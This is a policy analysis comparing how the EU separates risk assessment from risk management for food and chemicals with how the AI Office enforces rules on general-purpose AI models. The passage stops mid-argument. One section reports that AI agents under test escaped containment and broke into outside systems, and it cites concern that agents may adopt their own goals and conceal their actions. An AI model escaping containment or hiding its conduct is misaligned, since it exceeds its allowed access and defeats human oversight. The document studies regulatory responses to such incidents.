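# Separating risk assessment from risk management in EU enforcement of general-purpose AI rules

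## What are risk assessment and risk management?

Risk assessment is the scientific work of finding out what harm something could do, how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Risk management is deciding what to do about the risk, weighing the science alongside law, cost and public values. For example, a toxicologist assesses the risk of a pesticide by working out how much of its residue a child can safely eat, and a minister then manages that risk by banning the pesticide or leaving it on sale with a stricter limit.

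For food and chemicals, the European Union gives risk assessment and risk management to different bodies. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which the EU founded in 2002 after the BSE or "mad cow" crisis, assesses food risks but has no power to authorise or ban anything. At the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), expert committees give opinions on chemicals to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission and the member states then decide. For the most capable AI models, the EU's AI Act of 2024 instead left both tasks with the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Whether the AI Office should divide them too depends on what each task involves and on which of several ways it would divide them.

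### The definitions in food law

Article 3 of the EU's General Food Law, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (European Parliament and Council, 2002), defines a hazard as an agent in food, or a condition of food, that could damage health. It defines risk as a function of how probable and how severe the damage is. Pure caffeine powder locked in a factory store is a serious hazard but a small risk, because almost nobody will swallow it.

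Risk assessment, under the same article, is a "scientifically based process" with four steps: hazard identification, hazard characterisation, exposure assessment and risk characterisation. Risk management is a process "distinct from risk assessment" in which authorities weigh policy alternatives, consult interested parties, consider the risk assessment and "other legitimate factors", and, "if need be", choose measures. Because measures are required only "if need be", a decision not to act is also risk management.

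Article 6 sets different duties for risk assessors and risk managers. Assessors must base their work on the available scientific evidence and carry it out independently, objectively and transparently. Managers must take the assessment into account but do not have to follow it. They also apply the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a possible serious harm before the science is settled. Article 7 lets managers adopt provisional measures where an assessment has found a possible harm but scientific uncertainty persists. These measures must be proportionate, and managers must review them within a reasonable time.

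### Four steps with caffeine

In 2015 EFSA assessed caffeine at the Commission's request, after some member states raised concerns, including about energy drinks. EFSA's leaflet on the result, *Caffeine*, is short enough that each step of the assessment is easy to see.

Hazard identification establishes what in the food could cause harm. Here, the hazard is caffeine, which occurs naturally in coffee, tea and cocoa, and which manufacturers add to energy drinks and some food supplements.

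Hazard characterisation establishes what the substance does to people, and at what dose. In the short term, caffeine can interrupt sleep and cause anxiety. Researchers have linked excessive intake over longer periods to cardiovascular problems and, in pregnancy, to stunted growth of the foetus. EFSA's panel concluded that up to 400 mg a day raises no safety concerns for healthy adults. It set the level at 200 mg a day for pregnant women and proposed 3 mg per kilogram of body weight a day for children and adolescents.

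Exposure assessment estimates how much of a substance people take in. EFSA combined measurements of the caffeine in different products with 39 dietary surveys, which covered 66,531 people in 22 European countries. Average adult intake ranged from 37 to 319 mg a day, depending on the country. The data were incomplete. The surveys did not cover caffeine supplements, and for energy drinks EFSA used the caffeine concentration of the most popular brand, 320 mg a litre.

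Risk characterisation combines dose and exposure. The average adult was below the daily limit of 400 mg of caffeine everywhere, but heavy drinkers exceeded it. According to Medical Xpress' *More than four espressos a day can harm health* (2015), an AFP news report, 33% of consumers in Denmark went over the limit, against 17.6% in the Netherlands, 14.6% in Germany and 5.8% in France. An adolescent who weighs 50 kg reaches the proposed level at 150 mg a day. A 250 ml can of energy drink contains 80 mg at EFSA's assumed concentration, so two cans exceed that level.

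EFSA's role ended there, and governments have since responded to the science in different ways. *Energy drinks consumption in minors* (Katsarova, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes an EU-wide warning label for high-caffeine drinks and national measures that vary. Several countries, including Poland, Hungary and Lithuania, ban sales to minors, while others rely on voluntary measures by shops. The Commission considers the 2015 opinion sufficient and sees no need for further EU action. The assessment cannot settle this disagreement, which is about how far the state should go to keep a legal drink away from minors.

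### The same steps for an AI model

The AI Act defines risk much as food law does. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the harm need not be to health. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many products. Its provider is the company that develops it and places it on the EU market. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm in the EU from the most capable of these models, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights. The law presumes that a model is among the most capable once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, according to the Commission's guidance on the Act.

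Suppose officials suspect that a new model would help criminals break into company networks. They can easily identify the hazard, which is the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, already lists cyber offence as one of four risks that providers must always assess under the EU's code of practice for these models. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model.

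Testers characterise the hazard by trying a model on hacking tasks and counting its successes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the main test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and completed 22 steps on average. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

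Unlike caffeine, models also change. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that the newest models were starting to exceed what the institute's tests could measure. Vanschoren calls cyber testing "quite mature" compared with tests for manipulation or loss of control, and that seems a fair description of the tests. But there is no agreed score below which a model raises no concern, equivalent to the 400 mg for caffeine.

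Exposure is even harder to estimate. Officials would need to know how many criminals would use the model, how often they would attack, whom they would choose and how well those victims defend themselves. Because criminals can't be surveyed about this, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. The experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage varied much more than their estimates of the probability that an attack succeeds. The spread also widened as the AI capabilities in question grew.

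A risk characterisation would then combine these estimates. In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim €200,000, so the expected damage is €10 million a year. If an AI model doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the expected damage rises to €40 million. Murray and colleagues built nine risk models in roughly this way, but with probability distributions instead of single numbers. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time raised the expected harm. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and the accuracy of the figures depends on guesses about attackers.

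The first step has a workable method for cyberattacks, the second has tests but no common standard, and the last two rely on little more than structured expert opinion. Developers mostly stop after the second step. Murray and colleagues describe the usual practice as checking whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and adding safeguards if it has, which does not measure the risk itself.

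The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) also divides the process differently from food law. A provider that uses the code to show compliance identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, determines whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they are not. In food-law terms, the first two steps are assessment, and deciding whether a risk is acceptable is management. The provider does both before the AI Office reviews anything.

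### Degrees of separation

A public authority can keep the two tasks apart to a greater or lesser extent. Four arrangements cover most cases.

| Arrangement | Who assesses | Who decides | What keeps them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team | The officials in charge of the case | The same officials | Nothing |
| Separate units (functional separation) | One unit of the body | Another unit, or the head of the body | Separate staff, documents or sign-off, under shared leadership |
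| Advisory panel | The body's own staff, with advice from outside experts | The body | The experts' independence |
| Separate agency (institutional separation) | A body with its own leadership, staff and budget | A different body | The law that creates the agency |

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) is a separate agency. The AI Office instead has an advisory body, the scientific panel, whose 60 independent experts can send it a formal warning about a model, called a qualified alert. An alert can lead the Commission to classify the model as one with systemic risk, but the experts do not run the assessment or make the decision. An office with an advisory panel could also put its own assessors and decision-makers in separate units.

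International food standards ask only for functional separation. Codex Alimentarius sets these standards under two UN agencies, the FAO and the WHO. Its *Working Principles for Risk Analysis* (2003) says that separation protects the scientific integrity of the assessment, prevents confusion over who does what and reduces conflicts of interest. A later version, *Working principles for risk analysis for food safety for application by governments* (2020), asks for separation only "to the degree practicable". The EU went well beyond this international norm by giving food risk assessment to a separate agency.

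Even a separate agency works in constant contact with the managers. The managers choose the question, as the Commission did with caffeine, and the 2003 principles describe interaction between the two sides as essential. Managers should also settle the risk-assessment policy in advance. The FAO describes this policy as guidance for value judgements within an assessment, such as how wide a safety margin to use. If the finished assessment leaves important uncertainties, the Codex principles make the manager responsible for resolving what they mean for the decision. Scholars disagree about whether scientists can hand over all the value judgements in this way.

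### Two separations that are easy to confuse with this one

Some critics of a regulator want to separate regulation from industrial promotion because they worry that a body responsible for making an industry grow will regulate it too leniently. This worry has some basis here. The European Commission describes the AI Act as a law to promote the uptake of AI as well as to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and nearly €700 million is committed to an EU programme for generative AI that the Commission advertises to companies. Separating the AI Office's scientists from the officials who make decisions would not solve this problem, because those officials would still work for an institution that wants European AI to succeed.

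Others want to separate enforcement from politics, so that an independent authority rather than a politically led institution decides whether to fine a company or restrict its model. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, any reference to the AI Office legally means the Commission, so the Office's enforcement decisions are the Commission's. Creating a scientific agency to assess risks would leave those decisions with the Commission. Food law works this way. EFSA's *Risk Assessment Vs Risk Management* lists the risk managers as the Commission, the member states' authorities and the European Parliament, all of which are political or answerable to politicians. Conversely, an enforcer could be independent of politics but have a single team both assess risks and make enforcement decisions.

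EFSA has itself encouraged some of the confusion. In an article that Food Safety News republished as *Risk Assessment vs. Risk Management* (2014), it explained that the EU split the tasks to make clear "the distinction between science and politics". The split does mark that distinction, but it keeps politics out of only the scientific opinion, and the decision remains as political as before.

### Four tests

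In the same article, EFSA wrote that the split had "transformed the safety of Europe's food". EFSA was created on the principle of that split, so it can be expected to favour it. The claim is also too broad to check, so four narrower tests are more useful.

Capture means that a regulator or its experts come to serve the industry or the politicians they should be independent of. The test is whether a separate agency resists this better than a combined one. For precaution, the test is whether separation leads authorities to act sooner against possible harms or gives them a reason to wait for another opinion. For outsourcing, the test is whether an assessor can depend on outside work and still reach its own conclusions. This matters because EFSA has no laboratories and does no new research, so it relies on studies by others. For trust, the test is whether people believe an assessment more readily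 when it comes from a body that has no say in the decision.

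## How does the AI Office now assess risks and act on them?

The AI Office is part of a European Commission department rather than a separate body. The *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* (2024) placed it in the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), which handles digital policy. The office works to DG CONNECT's annual management plan and follows the Commission's internal procedures.

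### Enforcing the rules and promoting the industry

The 2024 decision gives the office two jobs, enforcement and promotion. For enforcement, the office develops tests of what AI models can do, watches for unforeseen risks, investigates possible breaches of the rules and helps to prepare the Commission's decisions. These tasks range from risk assessment to risk management, and the decision lists them together without separating the two. For promotion, the office must support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI, contribute to Europe's competitiveness and work with start-ups. The office's operating costs for both jobs come from the AI budget of the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's funding programme for digital technology.

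The second job may make the office soft on European companies. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, noted in October 2026 that the most capable models on the market came from the United States and China, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Officials who want European AI to succeed have no obvious reason to go easy on the companies behind those models, and might even be tempted to treat them more harshly. There is no public evidence so far of either leniency or undue harshness.

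The office is not large. Some time before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so they are better suited to assessing hacking risks than harmful manipulation. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports DG CONNECT, and under the 2024 decision, the office must work on model testing with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, another Commission service. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and evaluation, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents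 model providers.

A safety unit of mostly technical people looks like the beginning of functional separation. But the 2024 decision does not mention units, so the office's managers decide where the safety unit's work ends and the enforcement officials' work begins, and they can move that boundary without changing any law.

### From the first question to a fine

Suppose again that officials suspect a new model would help criminals break into company networks. Since August 2026 the Commission has had five kinds of power it can use in such a case, though not necessarily in this order.

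| Step | What happens | Assessment or management? | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | The provider hands over documents and answers questions | Mostly assessment, but choosing whom and what to ask is management | The AI Office prepares the request and the Commission issues it |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Testers examine the model | Assessment of the risk, or a check that the provider obeyed the law | AI Office staff, or experts whom the Commission appoints |
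| Interim measures (Regulation 2026/1755) | The provider must act at once, for instance by keeping the model off the market | Management, on a provisional assessment | The Commission |
| Measures (Article 93) | The provider must comply, add safeguards or withdraw the model | Management | The AI Office prepares the decision and the Commission takes it |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider pays for a breach | Management | The AI Office prepares the decision and the Commission takes it |

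Even a request for information mixes risk assessment with risk management, because the same officials choose the question, read the AI provider's answer and decide whether it is good enough. For caffeine, by contrast, the Commission chose the question and EFSA answered it.

Under *Article 92* of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the office can evaluate a model for two reasons. It can check whether the provider has met its obligations, if the documents are not enough to show this, or it can investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. Only the second is risk assessment in the food-law sense. In the hacking example, a compliance check would establish whether the provider ran the required tests, while a risk investigation would establish how much damage criminals could do with the model. The answers can differ, since a provider may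 run every required test and still have a dangerous model. The Act provides a single power for both, and the same staff can do both in one evaluation. Before any evaluation, the office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the board's consent.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to the level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the testers try. Unlike EFSA, the AI Office can therefore examine the product directly, provided that it has enough skilled staff, and it can appoint outside experts to do the work.

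The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, the Commission needs both an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and a finding that the provider has, at first sight, infringed the Act. Under food law, by contrast, authorities can take provisional measures even if nobody has broken a rule.

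The gap may be smaller in practice, because providers of the most capable models have a general duty to mitigate systemic risks. The Commission could argue that a dangerous model is itself evidence of a breach of that duty. But officials would then have to accuse the provider of a breach before they could act on a scientific concern, and the provider's lawyers would contest both the accusation and the science.

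Article 93 is closer to food law. It lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its obligations, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can ask for safeguards once an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, which is the nearest the Act comes to putting assessment before decision. But how serious a concern must be is partly a value judgement, and the Commission both runs the evaluation and makes that judgement. Providers can instead offer their own commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

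Fines depend less on science than the other enforcement powers do. They can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can be fined for breaking the Act's rules, withholding information or giving misleading answers, refusing access for an evaluation, or ignoring requested measures. A provider whose model is safe can therefore still be fined for not answering a request for information.

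The Commission handles fines as legal cases. It opens proceedings, sends the provider its preliminary findings, and gives it at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each request for information restarts that period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must adopt a decision closing the case. It can reopen the case later, for instance if the model's systemic risks change significantly, and whether they have is again a scientific question.

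This route does not require the Commission to obtain an opinion from an independent scientific body or to write up its own scientific findings separately from the legal case, though it may do both.

### What the scientific panel can do

The panel's 60 members are independent scientists. Most work at universities, and according to the European Commission's page on the panel, the rest come from independent research, civil society and organisations linked to the public sector. Members may not work for a model provider while they serve. Several, including Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, also helped write the code of practice for providers.

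The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Members can start work on an alert at any time without asking the Commission, but issuing it requires a simple majority of 31 of the 60 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 or to close the alert. The two weeks begin only once the alert is complete, and the office can delay the start by asking for more information. If the office closes the alert, the regulation does not require it to tell the panel why.

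Thirty-one votes is a high threshold for an early warning. The regulation's preamble justifies the majority requirement by the consequences an alert can have for a provider, and the requirement does prevent a few alarmed experts from triggering an investigation. But the members have very different specialities, so for the hacking model, experts in cyber offence would have to persuade colleagues who specialise in risk methodology or measuring computing power.

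They would also struggle to show those colleagues the evidence. The panel cannot question a provider directly. A rapporteur, the member who leads a task, can ask the AI Office to do so if at least a third of the members (20 of 60) agree. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The office weighs the request against the provider's trade secrets and can refuse, though in this case it must give reasons.

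If the office agrees, only the rapporteur and two contributors see the provider's reply, and only for a limited time. The office can withhold the reply even from them if it foresees a risk to data security. If those three propose an alert based on the reply, at least 28 of the 31 members who must vote for the alert will not have seen the reply. Only an appointed rapporteur can make a request, so members who begin an alert on their own initiative seem to need an appointment first.

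The Commission largely controls the panel's appointments. Under the same regulation, it chooses the members and appoints the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation. The members have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës for these roles. The Commission also appoints the rapporteurs and contributors for most tasks, after consulting the chair. The AI Office runs the panel's secretariat together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, and the panel can adopt rules of procedure only if the secretariat proposes and accepts them. The Commission pays experts for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members are not paid for preparing an alert on their own initiative, which is the most independent thing they can do.

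The arrangement gives the office a good deal of control over how the panel spends its time, and the panel is unlikely to warn about something it never had time to study. But none of this shows that the Commission influences the experts' conclusions. Members must not take instructions from anyone, and a secretariat that knows the office's cases can be useful to them.

Under the strangest provision, if the AI Office decides to act on an alert, the secretariat consults the chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on which measures to take. This is like having three members of EFSA's caffeine panel go on to advise ministers on whether to ban energy drinks for teenagers.

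The Commission needs to know whether a proposed safeguard would stop the hacking, and the people who have studied the model are well placed to judge. This is still assessment, though of the remedy rather than the model. But advice on "the adoption of the measures" can easily extend to which measure to choose and how strict to make it, and those choices also involve cost, law and public values. An expert who expects to help shape the remedy may also write the alert with that remedy in mind.

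When the Commission appoints a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf, the regulation requires it to check whether this would compromise the member's current work for the panel and, if so, to give the panel work to someone else. The regulation has no such rule for an expert who helps write an alert and later advises on the measures, although that overlap is more serious.

### The case of OpenAI and Anthropic

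In summer 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of outside organisations. The companies disclosed the incidents around 2 August, when the AI Office gained its powers.

According to Mätzler, the AI Office formally asked model providers for information for the first time on 24 August, with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. Until then, in Mätzler's experience, its supervision had been very cooperative. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a speech in which Virkkunen said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One security question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

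OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to the Euronews report that Constantin summarises. This step combined risk assessment with risk management. To call the documents insufficient, officials needed some idea of what a sufficient account of the risk would contain, which is a scientific matter. The insufficiency was also the legal reason for escalating the case. The same office made both the scientific and the legal judgement, and it has not published its reasoning for either.

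The scientific panel became involved on 9 October, when the Commission convened a special meeting with Virkkunen. According to the European Commission, the agenda was loss-of-control incidents, recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) and how well people can monitor models. After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the requests for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to describe every time a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

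These sensible questions fit the steps of a risk assessment fairly well. A full list of breaches helps to identify the hazard, the question about the effect on the EU concerns exposure, and the question about changes concerns the companies' own risk management. But the expert panel had little time, five days at most if Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October, refers to the same requests. When the panel's members first met in person on 23 November, they were still discussing the scope of their initial work on loss of control, cyber risk and several other subjects.

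So far the panel has advised on the wording, whereas in the caffeine case the scientists wrote the answer. According to the Commission's account of 25 November, the panel had supplied questions. The account mentions neither an opinion on the incidents nor a qualified alert.

On 21 September, the UN's scientific panel on AI, which has 40 members and no power over either company, published a brief assessing the OpenAI incident. According to its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were neglected. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. It also concluded that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can keep more capable agents under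 control. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and also sits on the EU one. The EU therefore has access to people who can write such an assessment within a few months, but the AI Act's procedure does not require the Commission to ask them for one.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on 6 December. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". Opening an investigation would be a risk management decision. The Commission can gather evidence before and after that decision, so it need not finish its assessment first.

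Before the science matters, the Commission may have to show that the Act applies to the two incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. Virkkunen says the Act "covers the whole life cycle" of these models. A separate scientific agency could not settle this dispute, because it is about what the law means.

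Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The case would then depend on whether the companies should have foreseen that their agents could escape. Although lawyers can say what standard of care the Act demands, professional model testers are needed to judge what a competent assessment would have caught. Because no alert appears to have started this case, the rule that involves panel experts in the measures would not apply, and the Commission can decide how much to consult them.

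## How does the EU divide the two tasks for food and chemicals?

Until the late 1990s the Commission handled food safety much as it now handles AI models. It made the decisions and also ran the committees of scientists who advised it. The veterinary committee belonged to its agriculture department and the food committee to its industry department, and both departments also looked after the interests of businesses. EU food law had grown out of the common agricultural policy and the single market. Protecting health was not yet its explicit overriding aim, according to the European Commission's *The REFIT Evaluation of the General Food Law* (2018).

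### The BSE crisis

BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, spread among British herds in the 1980s through feed that contained the remains of other cattle. For years, British ministers assured the public that beef was safe. According to a judgment in the BAILII case-law database, the government's independent scientific advisers reported on 20 March 1996 ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease, in people under 42. They thought exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation.

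Demand for beef collapsed across Europe. By March 2011 doctors had reported 175 cases of the variant in the UK and 49 in other countries. The EU's measures against BSE cost its budget a net €6.9 billion between 1996 and 2006, and member states paid additional costs.

The European Parliament held an inquiry, which produced the Medina Ortega report. The inquiry found secretive decision-making, poor management inside the Commission, badly enforced inspections, too much weight given to narrow national interests, and an unclear relationship between scientific opinions and political decisions. National governments had read the scientists' warnings selectively, and scientists who thought the precautions were inadequate had faced obstacles.

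The Commission's 2018 evaluation attributes the neglect of public health to scientific advice that was not independent of risk management. This is probably right about the obstacles, since critical scientists are easier to sideline when risk managers run their committee. It is less convincing about the selective reading, because a government can also misread an independent opinion. A scientific agency would not have fixed the inspections either.

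### From committees to an agency

In 1997 the Commission moved its scientific committees from the departments for agriculture and industry to the department for consumer policy. Independent scientists now sat on eight specialised committees, five of which covered food and farming, and a steering committee coordinated the eight. About 40 officials supported their work. The committees delivered 256 opinions between June 1997 and January 2000.

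The committees were still part of the Commission, however. They had no budget of their own and could not choose their questions or speak to the public on their own initiative. They also struggled with their workload, which delayed both health measures and companies' applications, and they had hardly any data from the member states. The AI Office's scientific panel resembles these committees, although its members can start work on an alert without being asked.

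In 1999 dioxin, a toxic pollutant, got into Belgian animal feed through contaminated fat, and from there into chicken, eggs, pork and beef. It took about six months to identify the businesses and products involved. The Commission and the member states had no procedure for getting quick scientific advice and were unsure who should do what.

In January 2000 the Commission responded to the two crises with its White Paper on Food Safety, which proposed an independent food authority that would assess risks and inform the public about them but not make the rules. The Commission argued that letting the authority make rules would dilute democratic accountability, that the Commission needed this power itself to do its job under the EU treaties, and that the treaties would have to change first. The first argument is a matter of principle, while the second is also one you would expect from an institution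 asked to give up power.

The General Food Law of 2002 followed this plan, and EFSA started work in 2003. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)179* (2018), which accompanied a later reform, calls the separation the law's "single biggest innovation".

The EU's experience does not show whether a separate agency was necessary, because the advisory committees it found inadequate inside the Commission were poorly equipped. Several of the problems after 1997 came from a lack of money, staff and data. The Commission could have given its committees more of all three and let them choose their own questions, but nobody tried this because EFSA replaced the 1997 arrangement after only about five years.

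### Food: from a question to a vote

A food case often begins with a written request from the Commission to EFSA. Under the General Food Law, the Commission must explain the scientific issue and why it matters to the EU. EFSA can propose changes to an unclear question or refuse it, and can refuse a question it has already answered unless there is new science. It must give reasons for a refusal and publish them. The European Parliament and the member states can also ask for opinions, and EFSA can start work on its own initiative, as it did for 60 opinions between 2007 and 2014.

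EFSA passes the question to one of its 11 scientific panels, which cover subjects such as pesticides, genetically modified organisms and nutrition. Each panel has at most 21 members, whom EFSA's management board appoints for five years after an open call. Members keep their jobs at universities or national institutes. EFSA's staff or national institutes do much of the preparatory work. The panel then adopts its opinion by a majority of its members and records any minority opinion, and EFSA publishes both. A majority therefore requires at most 11 specialists in the same field to agree, compared with 31 members of the AI Office's much more varied panel.

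Commission officials may attend an EFSA panel's meetings. They may clarify a point if the panel invites them to, but they "shall not seek to influence discussions". Unlike the AI panel, an EFSA panel elects its own chair.

EFSA is not entirely independent of the risk managers. Since the 2019 transparency law, its management board has had a member from every EU country, two from the Commission, two from the European Parliament and four from consumer, environmental, farming and industry groups. The board chooses EFSA's executive director from a list that the Commission draws up. But board members must act independently in the public interest, and the panels, not the board, are responsible for the opinions.

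Once EFSA has published its opinion, the Commission drafts a measure, such as an authorisation, a limit or a ban. In most cases, the Standing Committee on Plants, Animals, Food and Feed, where officials represent the member states, must then vote on the draft. The draft is approved if at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population, vote for it. If there is no such majority for or against it, the Commission can take the draft to an appeal committee. If that committee is also deadlocked, the Commission may adopt the measure alone. For some measures, the Council, made up of national ministers, and the Parliament decide or can object.

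Member states therefore have real power over food decisions, but the Commission can restrict an AI model or fine its provider without their votes.

Several member states complained to the evaluators that the Commission does not consult them on the question it sends to EFSA, although they later have to vote on the result. The wording of the question determines what the answer can be used for. If the Commission asks only whether an additive is safe at its current level of use, the opinion will not help a government that wants to know whether children should avoid it. The Commission and EFSA have since agreed to discuss questions before the Commission formally sends them. That should produce more useful opinions, though it also means that risk managers talk to the assessors before the assessment begins.

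Separating the two tasks lets the Commission refuse a health claim on policy grounds without disputing the science, and EFSA does not have to adjust its opinion to fit health policy. For example, Dextro Energy, a German maker of glucose tablets, wanted to advertise that glucose contributes to normal energy metabolism. EFSA's experts agreed that it does, but in 2015 the Commission refused to authorise the claim because it would encourage people to eat more sugar when health authorities were advising them to eat less. The company challenged the refusal in court and lost.

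### Chemicals: two committees in one agency

The REACH regulation of 2006, the EU's main law on chemicals, created ECHA and divides the two tasks differently. REACH lets the EU restrict a substance in ways that range from limiting its concentration in toys to banning it completely.

A restriction begins with a dossier written by a member state or, at the Commission's request, by ECHA's staff. The dossier both describes the risk and proposes a specific restriction. Two ECHA committees then examine the dossier.

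The Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) has nine months from the dossier's publication to say whether the proposed restriction is an appropriate way to reduce the risk. The Committee for Socio-economic Analysis (SEAC) has 12 months to weigh the restriction's costs and benefits for society, including whether companies have alternatives to the substance. SEAC publishes a draft opinion for comment before adopting the final one.

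ECHA sends both opinions to the Commission, which has three months to draft a restriction if it finds that the risk is unacceptable and needs action across the EU. If the draft differs from the original proposal or does not follow the opinions, the Commission must attach a detailed explanation. The member states then vote on the draft, and the Parliament and the Council can still object.

The restriction on microplastics, which the Commission adopted in 2023, shows how the two committees can differ. Many artificial football pitches use rubber granules, which escape into the environment. The options were to ban the granules after a transition period or to make pitch owners contain them, for instance with barriers. RAC preferred the ban because it would reduce pollution more reliably. SEAC left the choice to policymakers because it depended on how much they were willing to spend to reduce pollution.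 The Commission chose the ban, with an eight-year transition period.

| | EFSA panel | RAC | SEAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical question | How great is the risk from this substance? | Would this restriction reduce the risk? | Would the benefits to society justify the costs? |
| Who appoints the experts | EFSA's management board, after an open call | ECHA's management board, from candidates whom member states nominate | ECHA's management board, from candidates whom member states nominate |
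| Who decides afterwards | Usually the Commission, after a vote of the member states | The Commission, after a vote of the member states | The Commission, after a vote of the member states |

The EU therefore has two models of institutional separation. EFSA leaves costs and remedies entirely to the risk managers, while ECHA also gives expert opinions on them. Within ECHA, separate committees assess risk (RAC) and economics (SEAC), but this separation is only functional because they share a management board and a secretariat.

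ECHA's model makes the economic argument easier to check. In a food case, the Commission and the member states weigh the costs themselves, often in committee, and outsiders have to work out afterwards how much the costs mattered. In a chemicals case, outsiders can read SEAC's opinion and compare it with the decision. But ECHA's experts work much closer to the decision, and an expert who has to judge a specific restriction may find it harder to ignore who wants it and who would pay for it.

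The AI Act's rule that panel experts advise on measures after an alert looks less odd when compared with ECHA's practice. But ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) advises on a remedy as a whole committee, in a published opinion.

### What binds the decision-maker

Article 6 of the General Food Law lets risk managers weigh "other factors" alongside EFSA's opinion but does not define them. The law's preamble, as originally published (European Union, 2002), explains that a scientific assessment cannot always provide all the information a decision needs. Its examples of other factors include societal, economic, traditional, ethical and environmental ones, and whether authorities can enforce a rule. The list is open-ended, and the Commission has also counted animal welfare, food quality and whether consumers would accept a product.

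The list is so long that a determined risk manager could find a legitimate reason for almost any decision. The main legal limit comes from a court case about antibiotics for farm animals.

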